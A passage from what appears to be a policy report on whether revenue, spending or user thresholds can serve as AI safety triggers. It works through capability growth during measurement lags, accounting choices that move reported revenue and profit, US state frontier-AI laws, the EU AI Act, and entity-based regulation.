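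These results come from an invented economy, and the paper stresses that they are not forecasts. They also depend on people earning well above the least they would accept. In another version, that minimum is much higher, so wages have no room to fall and AI replaces people while pay stays the same. Minimum wages, union contracts and employers' reluctance to cut pay could have the same effect in a real economy.

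So far the evidence doesn't clearly favour wages. In one study that Imas and colleagues cite, starting pay in exposed occupations dropped by 4.2%, less than junior employment fell in the others. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different workers and periods, but it suggests that a regulator should watch starting pay and junior hiring together.

Employment can also change suddenly in the model. AI replaces people gradually if they work in the same firms, but if they work in separate firms, all the human firms can close once AI firms become slightly cheaper. In one example, specialist employment drops from 12 to zero when AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. The paper warns that an economy near its tipping point could be reorganised by "a coordination improvement too small to register on any benchmark". Stable employment figures would then be no evidence that employment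 would remain stable over the next year.

### Capability gained during the lag

The danger of a lag depends on how much AI improves during it. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is simple:

number of doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

METR's time horizon is a convenient measure of capability because it has no upper limit. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023.

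Newer results from other tests are in the same range. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in the nine months to July 2026, doubling every three and a half months, though better set-ups helped. OpenAI's agents took seven months, from March to October 2026, to double their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so they can't keep doubling for long, but seven months is a reasonable doubling time to assume if progress is slower.

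| Lag | Doublings, at 4.3 months each | Increase in time horizon | Doublings, at 7 months each | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7 | 1.6 times | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 7 times | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 5.6 | 48 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 3 years | 8.4 | 330 times | 5.1 | 35 times |

Suppose models become dangerous when they can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and a revenue trigger fires a year later. At the faster rate, the newest models could by then do tasks of about 55 hours, more than a working week. At the slower rate, they could do 26-hour tasks. If the lag were three years, the faster rate would bring them to 2,600-hour tasks, more than a year of full-time work.

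The three-year figures assume that the trend continues, which it may not, and a task 330 times as long is not 330 times as dangerous. But the calculation shows why a lag that economists would consider short can be very long for a safety trigger. Electric motors improved between the 1880s and the 1920s, but they did not become hundreds of times better.

The lags themselves are rough, and for some measures there is nothing yet to date:

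| Measure | Lag behind capability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Months | GPT-4 waited seven months for release, and people adopt new models quickly |
| Developer revenue | Months, perhaps up to a year | Sales start at release but take time to build |
| Use by firms | Years | About a quarter of US businesses used AI four years after ChatGPT's release |
| Junior hiring in exposed occupations | Two to three years | Studies found a fall by August 2025 |
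| Productivity within firms | More than three years for most | Nine in ten executives had seen no effect by early 2026 |
| National productivity, unemployment and growth | Unknown | Nobody has yet identified a clear effect of AI |

The last row could mean that the effects are still on their way, or that the AI of 2022 to 2025 was never good enough to cause them, as Patel argued. National statistics can't show which explanation is right until something changes, so a regulator who chose one of these measures for a safety trigger would be accepting a delay of unknown length.

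## How pricing and accounting move revenue and profit

Revenue responds to a new capability within months, much sooner than productivity or growth, so it is the most practical economic measure for a safety trigger. But the developer sets the prices and, within accounting rules, decides how to report the sales, so revenue can change a great deal while the models stay the same. Most of these pricing and reporting decisions are ordinary business, but a firm could make the same ones to postpone a safety obligation.

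### How a price cut delays a trigger

If a firm's yearly revenue is *R* and grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time until it reaches a trigger *T* is:

years to trigger = ln(*T* ÷ *R*) ÷ ln(*g*)

Suppose a firm has annual revenue of $30 billion, its revenue triples every year, and the trigger is $100 billion. It reaches the trigger in about 13 months. If it halves its prices and customers use no more than before, it starts from $15 billion and needs about 21 months.

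| What the firm does | Starting revenue | Yearly growth | Time to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its prices | $30 billion | 3 times | 13 months |
| Halves prices, and use stays the same | $15 billion | 3 times | 21 months |
| Halves prices, and use rises by half | $22.5 billion | 3 times | 16 months |
| Halves prices, and use doubles | $30 billion | 3 times | 13 months |
| Keeps its prices but grows more slowly | $30 billion | 2 times | 21 months |

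METR estimated that the length of task that models can do doubles every 4.3 months. At that rate, it would more than triple during the extra eight months or so.

The growth rate matters as much as the price and is hard to estimate. *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter sales were nearly three times those of a year earlier. But according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026), its annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months. It would grow from $50 billion to $100 billion in under eight months if it went back to tripling each year, but would not reach $100 billion if it stayed flat.

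### Falling prices, free use and bundles

It would not be unusual for an AI firm to halve its prices, because the cost of a given level of performance has been falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

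If customers wanted only last year's abilities, they would have to use 13 times as much of them to keep developers' revenue level. Developers avoid losing revenue by selling newer, more expensive models. But the old abilities still matter for safety. If help with a cyberattack cost $13,000 last year and costs $1,000 now, many more criminals can afford it, while the developer may earn less from it.

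A regulator could try to correct revenue for falling prices, but would first have to decide how fast they fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several methods. Prices fell by about 10% a year when Zhu followed the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do with software. After an adjustment for quality, they roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens, the pieces of text that developers charge for. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of price declines, from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

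These differences are too large for a trigger to depend on. A firm whose revenue triples has sold six times as much AI if prices halved, and 39 times as much if they fell 13-fold. The regulator would do better to leave revenue unadjusted for price changes and set a separate threshold for use.

A free service can have a huge audience and no revenue. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Adverts earn money from users who pay nothing, so they could raise OpenAI's revenue without any improvement in its models.

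Bundling can hide AI revenue. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 office subscription and keeps the price at $30. It could attribute almost any part of the $30 to AI. US accounting rules generally tell firms to divide the price according to what each product would sell for alone, but if nobody sells the assistant alone, the firm has to estimate its price.

### Sales through a cloud partner

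Many customers buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. Suppose the customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20. The developer can record the sale in two ways:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's share, recorded as an expense | $20 | $0 |
| Left to cover the developer's other costs | $80 | $80 |

The developer's revenue is 25% higher if it records the sale gross rather than net, though it ends up with the same money. It records the sale gross if it is the principal and net if it is only an agent. The accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says this depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. She adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different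 conclusions.

On a $100 sale through a cloud partner, Anthropic considers itself the principal and records the full $100. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, which can be much less than $80. Semafor reported that OpenAI counted 20 cents of a $1 sale through a cloud partner. The April 2026 amendment ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, so $100 spent on OpenAI's models through Azure now adds nothing to OpenAI's revenue, even if the customer uses the same model as before.

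OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently, though both comply with US accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). In September 2026, news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but Mills reported in October that it was $50 billion by the company's usual method. The higher figure came from an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method. A regulator that had set a trigger at $60 billion and relied on the reported figures would have declared it met in September and withdrawn the declaration in October. A firm whose revenue triples each year would take almost four months to grow from $50 billion to $70 billion.

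Anthropic's revenue figure depends less on the accounting method. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that net booking would lower its revenue by 6–10%. If revenue tripled each year, that would delay a trigger by about a month at most. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. Together, these figures suggest that the cloud companies keep roughly 12–20% of those sales.

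OpenAI has criticised the method behind the $70 billion figure. According to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic's treatment of its deals with Amazon and Google artificially boosted its revenue. Dresser had a commercial reason to say so, but investors were right to want both companies' figures calculated the same way.

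A trigger based on the whole industry's revenue could also count the same money twice, because a developer and its reseller can both report revenue from the same customer. To estimate the industry's total, Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* subtracts $11 billion of overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI and another $7 billion for Anthropic and its cloud partners, though the $7 billion is Dubach's own assumption.

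### Run rates and revenue already earned

The $50 billion and $70 billion were both run rates, which project recent sales over a full year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of sales to pay-per-use customers by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. OpenAI's calculation is similar, according to The Decoder.

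If the run rate is 28 days of revenue multiplied by 13, a customer who spends an extra $100 million on a four-week project adds $1.3 billion to it, even if the project is never repeated. A firm just below a threshold could stay there by asking such a customer to wait, or by offering discounts during those 28 days.

Growth also separates a run rate from the money a firm has actually received. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *g* a year, then:

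revenue over the past year = current annual rate × (1 − 1/*g*) ÷ ln(*g*)

For a firm that triples each year, this is about 61% of the current rate. The table shows the figure each measure would give on the day such a firm's sales reached a rate of $100 billion a year.

| Measure | Result on that day | Extra time to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Last 28 days, times 13 | $96 billion | Two weeks |
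| Latest quarter, times four | $87 billion | A month and a half |
| Last four quarters added together | $61 billion | Five and a half months |

Accountants then need time to prepare the figures, and auditors to check them. A trigger that uses only audited annual accounts can fire even later. If a firm passes the threshold in February and its financial year ends in December, the first audited accounts to show it will appear about a year later.

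In autumn 2026, OpenAI's annual revenue could reasonably be put at $13 billion, $40 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion, depending on the measure. The company took in about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $40 billion, which is $10 billion less than the $50 billion run rate. Its last full-year figure was about $13 billion for 2025, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln* (2026).

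*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave its third-quarter revenue as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, and calculates that this is about $16.9 billion. A law that used revenue as a trigger would have to require companies to report the amount in dollars.

### Five versions of Anthropic's profit

Profit is even easier to move than revenue because it depends on costs as well as sales. Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public, on October 26, 2026. The filing allows at least five answers to the question of how much the company made in the first half of the year:

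| Measure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $693 million |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $1.6 billion |
| Free cash flow | $3.45 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.9 billion |

Most of the net loss came from the rising value of Anthropic's shares. The company had issued convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the $72.4 billion increase as a loss. Nolan calls the net loss one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. If a regulator had used net profit as a safety trigger, Anthropic would have moved further from the threshold as investors became more confident in its models.

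Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to a filing quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A profit trigger for large technology companies might have counted that increase as a gain, even though Amazon had not sold anything.

The adjusted profit leaves out some charitable contributions and the shares that Anthropic gave to employees. These shares are a real cost to existing owners, but a company can reasonably want to show how its business performs without that cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates free cash flow, which is the cash that the business brings in minus its spending on equipment.

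OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue. Landymore notes that the loss grew from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter even though revenue rose by about half.

### Training costs and chip lifetimes

A developer's spending on new models lowers its profit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, some of it to serve customers and some for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If half was for training, Anthropic could have added nearly $5 billion to its quarterly profit by training nothing, while still selling the same models. This makes profit particularly unsuitable for a safety trigger, since the developer that spends the most on creating more powerful models may report the largest loss.

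Profit also depends on when a firm records its expenses. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and the firm expects to sell it for two years. If the firm records the whole cost at once, its first-year profit is $5 billion lower than if it spreads the cost evenly. US rules generally require firms to record research costs as they arise but let them spread some software development costs, so reported profit can depend on where research ends and development begins.

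Firms can also raise their gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what they sell, by recording some of that cost elsewhere in their accounts. The Information reports that some start-ups record part of the cost of running AI models as marketing. If a firm earns $100 and spends $60 on running models, its gross profit is $40. If it reclassifies $20 of that cost as marketing for free trials, its gross profit rises to $60, but its overall profit or loss stays the same.

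A developer's reported profit depends partly on how long it expects its chips to last. Suppose it buys $60 billion worth of chips. If it expects them to last three years, it records a cost of $20 billion a year. If it expects six years, it records $10 billion a year, so its profit is $10 billion higher in each of the first three years and $10 billion lower in each of the next three, when the shorter estimate would have left no cost to record. Either estimate could be honest, because a chip that is too slow for the newest models can still run small ones, provided the electricity doesn't cost more than the work is worth.

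The choice of lifetime affects data centers more than most businesses because so much of their cost is upfront. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Even spread over 20 years, the initial cost would be $1.9 billion a year, about twice the running cost.

Until recently, chip lifetimes mattered less to Anthropic's accounts because it mostly rented computing power. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some data centers that other companies operate. Buying chips will also affect EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), which generally subtracts rent but not the depreciation of chips that a firm owns. If a developer replaced $20 billion a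 year of rented computing with its own chips, its EBITDA could rise by up to $20 billion without any new customers or better models.

### Which companies count together

A revenue threshold needs a rule about whose revenue to add up. Suppose a developer with $120 billion in revenue splits into two companies, one selling to consumers and the other to businesses, each with $60 billion. Both use the same model, but neither would meet a $100 billion threshold. The owners might split the firm for tax or management reasons and avoid the trigger unintentionally.

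Mergers cause the reverse problem. If a company with $200 billion in advertising revenue buys a small AI laboratory, a threshold on total revenue would apply to the laboratory at once, whatever its models could do. A threshold on AI revenue alone would avoid that, but the company would have to decide how much of its advertising revenue came from AI.

A law could solve this by counting all companies under the same control together, but it would have to define control carefully, as Anthropic's structure shows. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, but no right to profit. A separate trust can elect most of the directors. Business partners mainly hold shares without votes. A law that identified a firm's owners by their share of the profits would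 miss both the founders' company and the trust.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and resellers, and that Anthropic owes them and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. When a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the supplier's computers, the supplier's revenue rises by $10 billion, while the developer's revenue doesn't change.

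A developer could inflate its own revenue by investing in its customers. If it invested $1 billion in a start-up that then spent the money on the developer's AI, its revenue would rise by $1 billion even though no new money had come in. It makes sense to exclude such sales in a commercial contract, but it makes more sense to count them for a safety trigger, because the start-up does use the model.

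### Value that never becomes revenue

Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers gain $172 billion a year from AI without paying for it. That is close to the generative AI industry's entire revenue. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the industry's annual run rate was about $175 billion in June, without double counting. The two numbers measure different things, but their similar size suggests that a revenue trigger could leave out a large part of AI's effect, even without counting developers' internal use.

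Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers publish the trained model, and anyone with enough computing power can run it without paying them. A developer could give away a very capable model and remain far below any revenue threshold. Epoch AI notes that in late 2025 the Chinese laboratories each had a run rate of less than $1 billion a year, and several of them publish their models. Better accounting wouldn't solve this, since the developer earns little revenue.

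### Who gains from an early or late trigger

A developer usually gains if a safety trigger fires late, but it also wants to impress investors, so it has good reason not to understate its revenue just before a large share sale. In its first public offering in November, Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

This pressure to report high revenue discourages a firm from cutting prices only to delay a trigger, because the cuts cost it money. It discourages accounting changes less, because professional investors know that switching from gross to net booking leaves profit unchanged, so the switch might do little harm to the share price. A firm that wanted more time would therefore probably change its accounting before it cut its prices.

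A company may want the trigger to fire early for a competitor. By their own accounting methods, Anthropic had about $16.9 billion in revenue in the third quarter and OpenAI about $10 billion, a gap that partly reflects differences in how they record cloud sales. If both grew at the same rate, Anthropic would reach a shared revenue threshold first, and OpenAI could gain customers while Anthropic had to slow down.

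A revenue trigger can also reward or penalise a company for tolerating misuse. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If it removes such customers sooner, it makes its models safer and reaches the threshold slightly later. That delay is justified, so a regulator shouldn't treat every fall in revenue as an attempt to avoid the rules.

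It is often impossible to prove why a firm cut a price or changed an estimate. Moving invoices from December to January to stay below a threshold is manipulation, but a firm may also delay them because a customer asked. A well-written trigger should produce nearly the same result in both cases, so that nobody has to prove a motive.

### What legal penalties add

Defenders of financial triggers can reply that misreporting audited accounts carries legal penalties that misreporting benchmark scores usually does not. Executives of listed American companies can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts, and investors can sue over misleading figures. A developer that runs a benchmark badly or chooses a favourable one normally risks only embarrassment.

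This is a strong argument against outright fraud. It also helps explain why the S-1 was so much more informative than Anthropic's earlier figures. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company had until then published run rates but no quarterly revenue or net income.

But the penalties apply to false statements, and nearly all the choices described above are lawful. An auditor checks whether accounts follow the rules, not whether they show how close a company is to building something dangerous. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't guarantee the accounts either. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus."

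Investors are also more likely to sue when a company overstates its revenue than when it understates it, since overstatement tends to make them pay too much for shares. But understatement is the greater danger for a safety trigger. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so outsiders know its finances mainly from leaks and from what it tells investors.

A legislature could remove much of the difference by making it a crime to submit false safety test results. It could also require private developers to file audited figures. The advantage of accounts is that the auditors, rules and courts for them already exist.

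### Drafting rules

A regulator that wanted to use financial figures could close most of these gaps in the text of the rule.

| Gap | Drafting rule |
|---|---|
| Price cuts and free services | Set a second threshold on use, and let either one fire the trigger |
| Bundles | Count a fixed share of the bundle's price unless the firm can show what the AI would sell for alone |
| Gross and net booking | Count what final customers pay, whoever sends the bill, and count each sale once in industry totals |
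| Run rates | Use the latest quarter times four, and require the figure in dollars |
| Changes of method | Calculate revenue by the old and new methods for two years and use the higher result |
| Choice of profit measure | Avoid profit, or name one measure and leave out revaluations of shares and notes |
| Training costs and chips | If the rule uses profit, add training costs back and set one chip lifetime for every firm |
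| Splits and affiliates | Combine companies that share control or sell the same model, and define control by votes and board appointments as well as profits |
| Sales to customers the developer has funded | Count them for safety, but report them separately |
| Revenue that falls back below the threshold | Keep the obligation until the regulator lifts it |
| Private companies | Require quarterly figures that an auditor has reviewed and an executive has certified |
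| Open-weight models | Use a test of the model's abilities, because revenue can't cover them |

The gross rule could be hard to apply because the developer may not know what a reseller charged. The regulator would need the power to ask the reseller.

These rules would have made OpenAI and Anthropic easier to compare in autumn 2026. Anthropic already counts cloud sales gross, and its third-quarter revenue times four is about $68 billion. The same calculation for OpenAI, using its usual accounting method, gives $40 billion. If counting cloud sales gross raised OpenAI's figure by 40%, the same increase as from $50 billion to $70 billion, it would be about $56 billion. A $60 billion trigger would therefore have applied to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. Using the run rates that news outlets reported in September, it would have applied to both.

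## What revenue, spending and adoption thresholds can be used for

Three American states use revenue to decide which companies must follow the strictest rules. This is easier than using it to judge how dangerous a model is, because the threshold only has to separate large developers from small ones. If a $60 billion trigger applied to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, that would be weak evidence of which company had the more dangerous model.

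### The $500 million line in state law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

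When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Large developers have further duties:

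- They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models.
- They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.
- They must send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.
- They must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of what it costs to run the scheme.

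Revenue also determines who can be fined for most violations. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report an incident, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two-part test. They impose similar duties, but the Illinois act also requires an audit.

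| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

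Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, and the law leaves the developer to write its own framework, so a developer could pass its audit by following a weak one. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

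Many companies fall outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Act doesn't treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts, licenses or builds on other companies' models. Accredited colleges in New York are exempt when they do academic research on AI.

The revenue threshold mainly measures whether a company can afford the extra duties. Revenue from any business counts, so a carmaker with $10 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a big enough model. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it might then need to pass another law.

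The revenue threshold is almost useless for telling when a model becomes dangerous. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $500 million in less than three days, so it will stay above the threshold whether or not its next model is dangerous. The threshold can also take effect late for a new company. A developer that earns nothing in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 doesn't become "large" until January 2029.

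From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets them, and whether a developer can tell before training a model that it will be covered. Revenue is easy to verify, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. But it is a poor way to tell developers in advance whether they will be covered, because a start-up can't know what it will earn from a model it hasn't built.

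### Business users in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses the number of users as a criterion, as well as computing power. It gives developers extra duties if a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

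The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, number of registered end users and impact on the EU market. That impact is presumed to be high once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

After a model reaches 10,000 business customers, the Commission still has to weigh the criteria and decide whether to designate it. It could decline to designate a popular model with modest abilities, or designate a very capable one with only 50 business customers. The developer of a designated model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

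The number of business users is a sensible measure of dependence on a model. If 10,000 firms build their services on one model, a single flaw could disrupt all of them. But a firm that registered once and never came back counts as much as a bank that uses the model all day. A reseller may count as one user even if it serves thousands of companies, and the count may miss people who download an open-weight model, since they don't need to register.

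The right threshold may also change as AI does. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Commission can amend the Act's thresholds itself, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. The Center wants the US Congress to order a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks.

### Regulating the company by what it spends

A legislature could also use spending to decide which companies to regulate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes rules that apply to the company as a whole instead of to particular models or uses. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

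One argument for economic thresholds is that the computing power used to train a model has become a poor guide to its ability. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it did more computation before answering. It probably used far less than 10^26 operations in training. The count is also open to dispute, because a developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run, or keep training a model after release, and a law would have to say which of these operations to include. Caputo (2025) argues that a shift away from ever-larger initial training runs undermines rules that depend on tracking them.

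They also think some risks come from a company rather than from any one model. For example, a developer might protect a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Danger can also come from two models used together, if one is a skilled agent without dangerous biological knowledge and the other is a weaker model that has that knowledge.

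Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law often sets a bank's duties by its size, because a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. By contrast, regulators approve drugs one by one, because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

The most important argument for using economic thresholds as safety triggers is that they avoid a weakness of dangerous-capability thresholds. If a law covered only developers whose models had shown a dangerous ability, developers would have good reason not to look for one. A spending threshold removes this incentive, because a company that has spent $1 billion is covered whatever its tests find. The law can then require the company to test for dangerous abilities on a fixed schedule and use the results to determine what happens next. This seems better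 than using either kind of threshold alone.

The idea of regulating companies has since gained some support in Washington. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers.

### Spending as an earlier signal

A developer has to pay for training before it has a model to sell, so spending rises before revenue does. Suppose a new company plans to spend $1.5 billion on research in 2027, releases its first model in February 2028 and earns $3 billion that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover it from the start of 2027. The states' revenue rule would not treat it as large until January 2029, two years later and almost a year after the release.

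New York replaced a spending threshold with a revenue threshold. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original version, which defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The 2026 amendment replaced that with the $500 million revenue threshold, to match California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this narrowed the group of developers with additional obligations. The change made the two states' laws more consistent, but it exempted companies that spend heavily on training and have little revenue. A company that spent $2 billion on computing to train frontier models and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the original wording, but it isn't now.

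Spending also reflects internal use, since the computing that a company's own researchers use costs money. A company can stay below a revenue threshold by not selling its models, but to stay below a spending threshold it would have to do less research or hide the cost.

### Where spending fails

The most obvious problem is that training could become cheaper. If the cost of training a model with given abilities fell threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. A fixed threshold would still cover the companies at the frontier, but a growing number of companies below the threshold could build what had recently been a frontier model. Lowering the threshold each year would cover those companies too, but would eventually also cover universities and small start-ups.

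Distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one, widens the gap between a model's cost and its abilities. If the original cost $900 million and the copy cost $30 million, a test based on the copy's own cost would treat it as a minor project, even though it may have many of the original's abilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that developers also count the cost of the original, or "teacher", model, which would put the copy at $930 million. It also warns that developers can leave out large parts of their work, such as discarded attempts, if the rules let them count only the final training run.

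Spending thresholds, like revenue thresholds, fail to cover open-weight models. Someone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and use it for a cyberattack while spending too little to reach any likely threshold. A thief could do the same with a stolen model. Laws can put duties on the original developer before it publishes the model, but a threshold on users' spending would miss nearly everyone who might misuse it.

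Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They argue that even then, the largest developers would need their own rules because the newest risks would appear at those companies first.

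They worry less about companies splitting up to stay below the threshold, because there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to notice.

A spending threshold also gives false alarms, because a company can spend $1 billion on a model that doesn't work. A false alarm matters little if the company only has to file reports and run tests, but it would matter a great deal if the company had to stop training.

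### What earnings can and can't prove

Customer spending can also be evidence of what a model can do, but high spending is more informative than low spending. If independent customers keep paying large sums for work that AI agents do without supervision, the agents can evidently do that work. If customers pay nothing, the agents may be incapable, but it may also be that the developer is keeping them for internal use, the law forbids their use, or firms have not yet adapted.

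Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's best model can do most office work unsupervised. If it can, there is a 30% chance that the developer will have large, verified earnings from such work this year. If it can't, the chance is only 1%, because customers would soon notice. The regulator can then calculate how much each result should change its mind:

probability of the ability if there are large earnings = (0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 97%

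probability of the ability if there are none = (0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 41%

Large earnings are nearly conclusive evidence, but their absence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 41%. If the developer doesn't sell the model, a lack of earnings shouldn't change the estimate.

The 30% figure is invented. Patel's 2025 argument implies a figure close to 100%, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies a much lower one. If the figure were 95%, a year without large earnings would leave about a 5% chance that the ability exists. A regulator who doesn't know which argument is right shouldn't be reassured by low revenue.

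High earnings need checking as well. Subscription income from a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot can work alone, and an "AI bookkeeping" service may employ hundreds of people to correct the AI's mistakes. An auditor would have to look at how much human time the work still takes and whether customers renew their contracts.

Even verified revenue shows only that an AI system can do the work customers bought. Revenue from customer support is little evidence of whether the system could help someone build biological weapons. But if customers paid a developer $200 million a year to have its agents find security flaws in their software, that would be direct evidence of an ability attackers also want. A regulator would therefore learn more from revenue broken down by type of work than from a single total.

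### A backstop that forces new tests

Only high earnings are strong evidence about a model's capabilities, so a regulator can use them to demand more safety work but should never accept low earnings as a reason for less. An economic threshold is therefore a backstop to the developer's scheduled tests for dangerous capabilities, with a high economic figure triggering an extra round in case those tests missed something.

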